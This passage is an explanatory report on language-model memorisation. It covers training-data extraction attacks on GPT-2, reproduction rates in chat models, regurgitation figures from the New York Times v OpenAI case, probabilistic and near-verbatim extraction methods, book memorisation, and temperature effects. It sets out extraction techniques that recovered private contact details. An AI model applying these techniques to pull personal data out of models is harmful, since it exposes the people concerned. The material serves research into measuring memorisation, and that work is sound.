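The decaying temperature is the best-known method in the study, but it produced the fewest confirmed memorised texts. This is probably because near-random tokens seldom form an opening that appears in the training data, while a few words from a real web page often do. The table covers only top-ranked candidates, so it can't show which scheme produced the most memorised text overall.

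### What came out, and how rare it was

Much of the memorised text was unremarkable. The largest groups were news (109 texts), log files and error reports (79), and licences and similar notices (54). But 32 texts contained contact details, and in half of these the details belonged to private individuals. One sample gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another 35 texts contained random-looking strings, such as the long identifiers that software assigns to files and users. Some of the memorised text no longer appeared on the web pages it came from.

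To measure how rare such text was, Carlini and colleagues called a string *k*-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it occurs in at most *k* training documents. They list nine random-looking strings with *k* = 1, ranging from 10 to 87 characters long.

But a single document can repeat a string many times. The 87-character string occurred ten times in its document, and the other eight occurred between 22 and 311 times in theirs. OpenAI went through the data about 12 times, so GPT-2 trained on even the least repeated string about 120 times. The result shows that a model can memorise a string from a single document, which matters for privacy, but it's weaker evidence about text that occurs only once.

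Another test used a document that listed Reddit links, some many times. The researchers prompted GPT-2 with the part that all the links shared and sampled 10,000 continuations. Among the links they report, GPT-2 XL produced every one that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest GPT-2 model produced none of the links, not even one that occurred 359 times.

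The 273 texts that came from web-page openings also show that a passage can be easy to continue even when it is hard to start. The researchers could not reliably get any of them back by giving GPT-2 the same 5 to 10 tokens again, but nearly all came back with high probability when the prompt included everything up to the start of the memorised part. Small changes in context can have a large effect. Greedy decoding gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly after "3.14159" and the first 799 after "pi is 3.14159".

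The 604 texts amount to 0.1% of the 600,000 samples. Carlini and colleagues call this an extremely loose lower bound, because they inspected only 1,800 samples. The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because GPT-2 is a base model, it wasn't responding to requests, and two of the three schemes were designed to reach unusual text. But the researchers also found at least one memorised text among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published, and no one had generated those to extract training text.

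### How much ordinary answers copy

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 prompts for everyday tasks, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022.

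Text counted as reproduced if it belonged to a run of at least 50 characters, or about eight words, that appeared exactly in the web text, with a deduction for anything the model could have copied from the prompt. The average share of reproduced text ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The rates were similar in 72,839 real conversations with older models.

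People reuse phrases too, so the researchers applied the same test to recent human writing. For short stories and explanations of everyday questions, the typical human text contained no reproduced run, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%. Film reviews were an exception, with a human average above 7%. The researchers found that 122 of the 135 human reviews that overlapped with the web text by 80% or more were plagiarised, mostly from older reviews on the same site.

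Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much reproduced text as creative writing, and the share reached 27% in encyclopedia articles. The researchers also asked for news articles about real events from before and after the end of a model's training data. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which the training data could have covered. So roughly half of the overlap in articles about those events would probably have occurred anyway, because news stories share stock language.

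### Stock phrases and distinctive text

An eight-word match can be a coincidence or a copy. One of the reproduced strings was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write. Another, from GPT-4o, began "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural" and appeared on only a handful of web pages. Aerni and colleagues accept that the distinction is fuzzy and subjective, and their averages of 7% to 15% include both kinds of match.

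Nearly all the answers contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Among the longest matches, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial. Code appeared in six of the nine longest matches that the researchers examined, although none of the prompts explicitly asked for it. Some other matches were quotations, which writers should reproduce exactly, but the models did not always name the right speaker.

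The researchers also told the models to write something that nobody could find online. This instruction cut the average overlap for Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to 6%, but the models tested with it still occasionally reproduced runs of 600 to 700 characters. Much of the average overlap therefore seems to come from habitual wording that a model can easily replace, while a few long passages are harder to prevent.

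The main results used T = 0.7, and switching to greedy decoding increased overlap only marginally. Greedy decoding never picks from the tail, so most of the text that these models reproduced in ordinary use must not have required sampling from it. The comparison did not include a temperature of 1 or above, and it measured average overlap, so it provides little evidence about rare passages that depend on an unlikely first token.

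### The disputed rate of 0.00012%

A lawsuit has produced figures from a far larger set of conversations. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. OpenAI responded that regurgitation was a "rare bug", as Fortune (2024) reported. In September 2026, OpenAI gave figures for how often it happens in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief asking the judge to decide the case without a trial.

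OpenAI's expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles at issue in the case, of which there are more than 10.8 million according to the trade publication PPC Land. He found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, which gives the rate of 0.00012%. The brief also lists rates from the publishers' own experts:

| Whose expert | Rate | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 830,000 conversations |
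| *New York Times* and Daily News group | 0.00011% | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 50 million |

The lower rates probably reflect smaller archives, if each expert searched only for the client's own articles. The Intercept's expert must also have searched more than the 20 million conversations, since a single match among those would give a higher rate. The longest passages the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words. In a parallel case that authors brought, OpenAI put the rate for books at 0.00007% at most, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

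An earlier range was much higher. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers thought only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim. The range can't have come from a search of the conversations, because OpenAI did not hand them over until the following month.

The experts looked only for particular publishers' articles, so none of these rates estimates how often ChatGPT reproduces training text in general. A copied Wikipedia paragraph or software licence would not count. That is one reason the rate is about 20,000 times lower than the 2.5% of answers in which Aerni and colleagues found 100 characters of existing web text. Another is that the prompts in that study favoured kinds of writing in which copying is more likely, while people use ChatGPT for many purposes.

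Even a low rate can produce many copies across billions of conversations. The 20 million conversations were less than 0.05% of the tens of billions that OpenAI had stored (Tobitt, 2025, *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*). If the rate held throughout, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances. Because this estimate is based on only 24 instances, the true figure could be anywhere between about 8,000 and 18,000 from sampling error alone.

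### Why the parties disagree

The experts' counts are close, so the dispute is mostly about which conversations they had to search. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in joint filings, asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, some in breach of a court order, and replaced about a tenth of those selected for the sample. They add that OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions. The judge called that version "unusable", according to the hearing transcript quoted in the motion. A later version had fewer redactions but still hid some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which the publishers say hampered their searches.

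These are one side's allegations. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI describes the dispute over stored conversations as a matter of users' privacy and objects that the *Times* wanted it to keep even chats that users had deleted.

Even without the replacements, the rate would probably have been very low. If the two million conversations that OpenAI replaced had contained regurgitated articles ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have had about 46 instances instead of 24, a rate of only 0.00023%. Redactions could have hidden more instances, because a redaction in the middle of a copied sentence breaks the match.

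The publishers also say that OpenAI built a filter to block copied text before it reached users. Such a filter would lower the count. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations from before the filter. OpenAI's brief later listed 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, which is the size of the two sets combined. If the total covers both sets, the experts reported at most 68 instances in the 88 million earlier conversations, a rate below 0.00008%, and the filter would not be the main reason for the low count.

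Another complaint is that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. This matters to the publishers because ChatGPT may copy an article it has just fetched. But such copying requires no memorisation, so those conversations should be counted separately when studying what sampling brings out of a model's weights.

Some of the 68 instances may not have been spontaneous either. OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. That could mean some of these users had asked for the article or pasted in part of it.

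OpenAI's expert also ran a test with prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, and none of the more than 68,000 answers contained regurgitated text. This suggests that regurgitation is rare, but a rate of one in 25,000 would still produce no instances in a test of that size about 7% of the time. The publishers' experts deliberately tried to extract articles, using more than 250 million prompts and models unavailable to the public, and got parts of up to 2.6% of the articles they targeted. Such experiments show what a determined person can get out of a model, but the conversation logs are the measure of how often ordinary users come across regurgitated text.

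In their own brief that September, the publishers argued only that Microsoft was liable for copied outputs. They said the question of OpenAI's liability had to wait until the judge ruled on their complaint about the logs, according to PPC Land. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a decision on the September motions in early November 2026.

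## How likely is a particular memorised passage to come out?

Conversation logs show how often copied articles appear across millions of chats, but not how likely any one passage is to appear. To estimate that probability, researchers split a training text into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix, and check whether it reproduces the suffix. Because the prompt already contains the opening, the test mostly measures how closely the model follows a passage once it has started.

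### The test with greedy decoding

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, so the researchers could take passages straight from the training data. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, using greedy decoding, exactly reproduced the passage's last 50 tokens (about 25 words in the Pile).

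Few passages in a random sample would have many copies in the training data. The researchers therefore chose 1,000 passages at each of many levels of repetition, up to about 900 copies, and did this for ten passage lengths. That gave them roughly 500,000 passages and three results:

- A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- The more copies a passage had in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it. Passages with only a few copies seldom came out, but some did.
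- With a 50-token prompt, the largest model reproduced 33% of the passages. With a 450-token prompt, it reproduced 65%.

These percentages are far too high for ordinary training text, because the sample over-represents repeated passages. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set.

GPT-2, which had trained on different web text, completed about 6% of the passages when given the same prompts, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases, which a model can continue without having seen them. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, so memorisation must be the main reason that larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages.

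A model that does not reproduce a passage when prompted with 50 tokens of the document may do so when prompted with 450, so a failed test is weak evidence that the passage cannot be extracted. However, someone who can supply 450 tokens of a document already has much of it.

### How greedy decoding misses a passage

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so a memorisation test that uses it can only return yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a test can return no for a passage that ordinary sampling produces regularly.

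In their example, Pythia 12B, another open model trained on the Pile, receives the first 50 tokens of a training text. For each of the next 36 tokens, the correct token is the most probable one. The 37th correct token is only the second most probable, so greedy decoding leaves the passage there and never returns to it. If sampling picks the correct token at that point, every remaining token is again the most probable one. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1 produces the entire rest of the passage 16.2% of the time.

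The memorised suffix is also more probable overall than the text that greedy decoding produces. This can happen because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step and ignores what follows. In an invented example, the first choice has a probability of 0.5 and leads to ordinary prose, in which each of the last 13 tokens has a probability of 0.8, so the total is about 3%. The second choice has a probability of 0.3 and leads back to the memorised text, in which each of the last 13 tokens has a probability of 0.99, so the total is about 26%. In the middle of a memorised passage, as well as at the start, the next token may therefore not be the most likely choice, but sampling can still select it.

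### Calculating the probability

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes or no with the extraction probability, p_z, which is the chance that one sampled continuation of the prefix is exactly the suffix. For a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix it is

p_z = P(z₅₁ | z₁ … z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁ … z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁ … z₉₉)

A researcher who knows the 50-token suffix of a passage can calculate its probability without drawing samples. Generating text takes one run of the model per token, but a single run on the whole passage gives the next-token distribution at every position. The researcher then applies the decoding rule to each distribution in the suffix, looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the passage, and multiplies the 50 probabilities.

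If every token of the 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, because a token with that probability ranks first. Sampling at T = 1 reproduces it only about once in 200 attempts. The decoding rule can also make p_z exactly zero, as top-k with k = 40 does if any of the 50 tokens ranks 41st or lower.

Repeated attempts add up in the same way as tail picks over a long text, so the chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a desired chance p and solving for n gives the number of queries needed:

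n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z), rounded up

For the passage with p_z = 0.162, the expected wait is about 6 queries, but 6 queries give only a 65% chance of seeing it. A 90% chance takes 14. The same formula gives the other rows:

| p_z | Expected queries | Queries for a 90% chance | Chance within 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 16.2% | 6 | 14 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 230 | 10% |
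| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,302 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 2.3 million | 0.001% |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The results matched the calculation.

The number of queries to allow for depends on the content. Someone looking for a phone number or a credit card number can often test each candidate elsewhere, so one correct answer may be enough even among a hundred wrong ones. A company can make this harder by limiting the number of queries.

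### What repeated queries find

The Pile includes emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 excerpts from them, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling at k = 40 and T = 1:

| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Most that sampling could extract |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

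The gap in percentage points is wider for the larger model, although the ratio falls from about seven to about five. The right-hand column assumes unlimited queries, but it still has a ceiling because top-k gives many suffixes a probability of zero. Some suffixes that count towards this ceiling would take an impractical number of attempts to generate, and a few may be ordinary sentences in which each token happened to rank in the top 40. With 500,000 queries per prefix to Pythia 2.8B, 4.4% of the suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing. That is half the ceiling, but more than three times the greedy rate.

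Greedy decoding overstates the risk for someone who makes only a few queries, because it counts a passage as certain to appear whenever every token ranks first, however narrowly. With sampling, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 queries per prefix before 1.3% of the suffixes had a 50% chance of appearing, and more than 169 before 1.3% had a 99.9% chance.

The greedy test can also rank two models in the wrong order. Under greedy decoding, more email was extractable from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B. With sampling, more was extractable from GPT-Neo at every number of queries tested, for the same required chance of success. A developer choosing the safer model by greedy rates alone would therefore pick GPT-Neo, the riskier of the two for users who sample.

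### Ruling out chance

A model sampled 500,000 times might produce some passages by chance, without having memorised them.

Hayes and colleagues tested how often suffixes appear by chance, using 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filter test collection as text the model had not seen. After 500,000 queries per prefix, 0.3% of the unseen suffixes had a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 4.4% of the Enron suffixes. When the required chance was lowered to 10%, the rate for unseen emails stayed effectively zero until the number of queries passed 50,000. Luck therefore explains little of the Enron result. But the two sets of emails came from different sources, and part of the difference could be because Enron's office emails were easier to predict.

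In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) require any claim of extraction to include a comparison with unseen text of the same kind. They begin with an absurd case, in which the prompt contains a passage and tells the model to repeat it. A chat model does this very well with its training data, but it does equally well with text it has never seen, so its success is not evidence of memorisation.

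Cooper and colleagues next examine a published method for detecting memorisation. It searches for a strange prompt that makes a model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter. The method succeeds with Llama 2 13B on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues also got it to succeed on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. Llama may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

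To set a fair threshold, Cooper and colleagues score a batch of unseen passages in the same way as the passages under test. Suppose they have 5,000 unseen passages and will accept a false alarm rate of 0.1%. They set the threshold at the fifth-highest unseen score and count a passage as memorised only if it scores higher. If a new passage is also unseen and comes from the same kind of source, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 5 in 5,001. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of how language models work, but it fails if the unseen passages differ from those under test in some other relevant way.

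One test of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of its training and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. With greedy decoding and a 10-token suffix, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate from the newer entries was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably good prediction, although these rates don't show which matches were memorised. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the newer entries turned out to be text that had been available before the cutoff.

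Short suffixes make a model look as if it has memorised more, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation. A model can often guess the next five words or so, but hardly ever the next 25. When Cooper and colleagues used extraction probabilities and allowed about 0.1% false positives, they could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes to memorisation, but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

For whole books, the threshold is very low. The researchers paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, and calculated the probability of every 50-token stretch. After they removed old material from the later books, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping* (the control for *The Hunger Games*), the most probable stretch of new prose had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book.

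Picking 50 tokens at random from Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 would match a given passage about once in 10²⁵⁵ attempts. A language model does vastly better on unseen prose because it writes grammatical English and follows the story. But a passage with an extraction probability of 0.1% is still at least 10¹⁸ times more likely than the best guess in any of the four control books, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

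Each of these thresholds is the highest score from a single control book, so it has no guaranteed error rate. In an earlier test with longer prefixes, a stretch of a different unseen novel reached 10⁻¹⁶. Claims about passages just above 10⁻²¹ are therefore much weaker than claims about passages near 0.1%.

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is practically impossible to sample. At a thousand queries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if its probability exceeds the threshold set using unseen text and someone could produce it with a realistic number of queries.

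### Near-verbatim copies

All the probabilities so far are for exact matches. A copy with one comma missing does not count as a match, although a reader or a judge would hardly notice the difference.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all continuations within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix 14.3% of the time. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Adding these and the other close variants that the researchers found brings the chance of getting the passage in a recognisable form to at least 71.6%, about five times the chance of an exact match.

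There are too many variants to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion versions that differ by at most two replacements. Researchers could draw samples and count the close matches, but if close matches have a total probability of 0.1%, they would need about 100,000 samples per passage for a reliable estimate.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search instead, which follows several continuations at the same time. Their version works like this:

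1. Start from the prefix and keep up to 20 partial continuations at every step.
2. Extend each of them with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
3. Keep the 20 candidates with the highest total probability and repeat.
4. At the last token, keep all 800, discard those more than five edits from the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The sum is a lower bound, because the search may drop some close variants but calculates the exact probability of each one it keeps. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. In one case where the researchers also estimated the total by drawing many samples, the search found 89% of it.

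A search that keeps the leading candidates will usually find any 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1%, because such a continuation consists mostly of the model's most probable token at each step. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the total below 0.1% (0.5¹⁰ is slightly less than 0.001). The continuation must therefore use the most probable token at 41 or more of its 50 steps.

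On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the four ways of counting gave these rates:

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small edits raised the rates slightly more than switching from greedy decoding to probabilities did. On newer Wikipedia text that the model had not seen, the rates stayed close to zero.

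The difference was greater for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B. The researchers found 1,606 passages whose probability reached 0.1% only when close variants were counted, and 1,289 of these had an exact probability of zero. One variant differed from the book only by a space after a dash, and the model produced it 78% of the time. An exact test can evidently miss a passage because of a typesetting quirk in the researchers' copy.

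Allowing five edits is sensible for a novel, but not for all rare content. A phone number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else, so for personal details and passwords, the probability of an exact match is still what matters.

### Two hundred books

The average rates in these studies are low, and AI companies have used such figures in court to describe memorisation as a rare fault. But an author who sues cares about whether a model memorised their particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of each of 200 books in 14 models.

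The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several companies used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random. They chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole collection.

Each test took 100 tokens from a book, used the first 50 as the prefix, and calculated the probability of the other 50, the suffix, under top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1. The first test started at the beginning of the book, and each later test started ten characters after the previous one. For *The Great Gatsby* this made about 27,000 overlapping tests. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. The main result for each book is its coverage, the share of its characters that lie in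 at least one extracted suffix.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, above 10% for many others, and close to the entire book for a few, including George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book that the model reproduces with at least the stated probability.

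| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

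All three models trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data is not enough to make a model memorise it. Model size alone doesn't determine how much is memorised either. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorised far less of *Harry Potter*, and the much smaller Pythia 12B memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than either of them at the 50% level. Popular books are probably quoted and copied much more often elsewhere in the training data, which would fit the effect of repetition in the GPT-Neo experiments.

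The researchers ran two kinds of control. Llama's probabilities for a 2025 novel never came near 0.1%, except for the copyright notice and well-known quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a Books3 title by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

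Even when coverage is high, a person would need to have the novel already to extract all of it with this method, because each test supplies the 50 tokens just before the target. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and let beam search continue. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. When they tried a similar procedure on *Sandman Slim*, the model named the hero correctly but made up its own story.

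The threshold of 0.1% is cautious, and a lower one reveals much more memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues used the threshold from each author's later book and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 queries per prefix, or 18.7% with small edits allowed. Most of the memorised text was therefore impractical to extract by sampling.

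These figures all assume T = 1 and k = 40, and the next section looks at other settings. They also come from models that simply continue a text. (Getting books out of commercial chat models takes other methods, which belong to a later section.)

### Does the model contain a copy?

If a chatbot prints a protected chapter, the output can infringe copyright, however unlikely it was to appear. Lawyers disagree about whether the model itself contains a copy. If its weights do contain a copy of the chapter, the developer may have infringed by creating the model, and anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if no one ever prompts for the chapter. Courts can also order infringing copies to be destroyed.

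Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In GEMA v OpenAI, brought by the German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, on different evidence. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the Munich ruling is under appeal and that no US court had decided the question by the summer of 2026.

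Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. Cooper and Grimmelmann argued that memorised text meets this definition because the model must hold it in its parameters. They also pointed out that a model produces such text only with some probability, which might be 1% or 35%, and that the law must address this.

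Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will look at how easy the work is to get out. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, discloses that he has represented AI companies in several of the cases the article discusses, including Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper is the computer scientist behind much of the research in this section. They expect three outcomes:

- If a short prompt reliably produces the work, as with *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B, the model probably contains a copy.
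- If thousands of attempts produce nothing, as with *Sandman Slim*, it probably does not.
- If the work appears only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, the model probably does not contain a copy in the legal sense, even though it has memorised the text in the technical sense.

The last of these is the most open to dispute. Lemley and Cooper reason that when one attempt in a thousand yields the protected text, the other 999 yield something else, and nobody would say that those texts were all already stored in the model. They compare the model to Microsoft Word, which can be used to produce any novel but contains none. They also mention *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates its planets by algorithm when the player arrives. A court would probably not treat a planet that no player has visited as already fixed in the game.

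But their own figures suggest that the comparison with Word is weak. The protected text might have a probability of one in a thousand, while each of the 999 other outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. The model is then 100,000 times more likely to produce the protected text than any one of the others, and the only plausible reason is that it trained on that text. Word is no more likely to produce one novel than another.

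The number of attempts needed also depends on the method. A passage that sampling produces once in a thousand attempts may still be the most probable continuation, and if so, beam search can often find it on the first attempt. Lemley and Cooper accept that a model's legal status could change as researchers find better ways to extract text. That rule would be awkward for developers, who could release a lawful model and later learn that a new search algorithm had made it infringing.

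Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object that researchers often fail to distinguish memorisation, a technical property of a model, from copying in the legal sense. According to Lemley and Cooper, they liken extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which holds some information but needs a separate system to produce the image. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study generates the text itself. The tests on unseen books support them, since the same prompting method failed to extract books that the model had not trained on. The tests can't settle how much of a work must be extractable, and with what probability, for the law to treat it as a copy.

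A finding that a model contains copies would not by itself decide a US case. A court might consider a copy that nobody can practically reach too trivial to count, although Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend existing doctrine. The developer could also argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In 2025, judges in US cases against Anthropic and Meta held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, and similar reasoning might protect a memorised passage that never reaches a user. In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues caution that the analysis would differ for open-weight models such as Llama, because the developer gives the public the weights and whatever they contain.

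## Does a higher temperature make memorised text more or less likely?

Most of the extraction probabilities in the previous section were calculated assuming T = 1. A higher temperature can make a memorised passage more or less likely, depending mainly on whether the training token ranks first at every step. For someone trying to extract many passages, the best temperature also depends on how many attempts they can make at each one.

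### Two worked examples

Suppose a model has memorised two passages, and the prompt contains the text that leads up to each. In both cases 50 tokens remain, and at every step the only candidates are the training token and one other token.

- In Passage A, every training token has a probability of 0.99.
- In Passage B, 49 training tokens have a probability of 0.999, but one has a probability of 0.3 and its rival has 0.7.

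Applying the temperature at each step and multiplying the 50 results gives the chance that one attempt produces the whole passage:

| Setting | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 99.5% | 16% |
| T = 1 | 61% | 29% |
| T = 2 | 0.8% | 9% |

Passage A becomes less likely with every increase in temperature. The odds in favour of the memorised token at each step fall from 99 to 1 at T = 1 to about 10 to 1 at T = 2. At that rate, the model picks a wrong token about once in 11 and will rarely produce 50 in a row without an error.

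In Passage B, a higher temperature makes the correct token more likely at one step and less likely at the other 49. Between T = 0.5 and T = 2, the chance of the weak token rises from 16% to 40%, while the chance of getting all the other tokens right falls from almost 100% to 22%. The full passage is most likely at a temperature of about 1.1, though barely more so than at T = 1.

Both examples overstate how often memorised text appears at high temperatures, because they assume one rival token per step, while a real model spreads the leftover probability over many. At T = 1.2, Passage A would appear 34% of the time with one rival per step, but only 0.2% of the time if 50,000 tokens shared the same 1% equally.

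### Finding the best temperature

The extraction probability p_z is a product, so its logarithm is a sum over the steps:

ln p_z = Σₜ [zₜ/T − ln Σⱼ exp(zₜⱼ/T)]

Here zₜ is the logit of the training token at step t, and zₜⱼ is the logit of token j at that step. As 1/T increases (that is, as the temperature falls), each term changes at a rate equal to zₜ minus the average logit at that step, where the average is weighted by the token probabilities at temperature T.

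If the training token has the highest logit at every step, this rate is never negative, and lowering the temperature always makes the memorised text more likely. If at least one training token ranks lower, the total rate becomes negative as T approaches zero, so the text is most likely at some temperature above zero. Its probability has only one peak because the rate can only fall as 1/T increases (the rate's derivative is minus the variance of the logits).

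At T = 1, the total rate equals the sum of the entropies of the next-token distributions minus the sum of the training tokens' losses, where the loss is −ln p. Lowering the temperature slightly from 1 therefore makes a passage more likely if its entropies add up to more than its losses. For Passage A, the entropies total 2.80 and the losses 0.50, so a slightly lower temperature makes it more likely. For Passage B, the entropies total 1.00 and the losses 1.25, so a slightly higher temperature does.

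A single run is enough to calculate p_z for a known passage and compare it across temperatures, because Hayes and colleagues point out that decoding rules only process the model's output.

### One attempt or many

For any single passage, the temperature with the highest p_z is the best choice however many attempts someone makes. That isn't true of a collection, because one temperature has to serve passages with different peaks. Take 100 passages like A and 100 like B. The table shows how many would appear at least once, on average:

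| Attempts per passage | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 115 | 89 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 181 | 197 | 67 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 157 |

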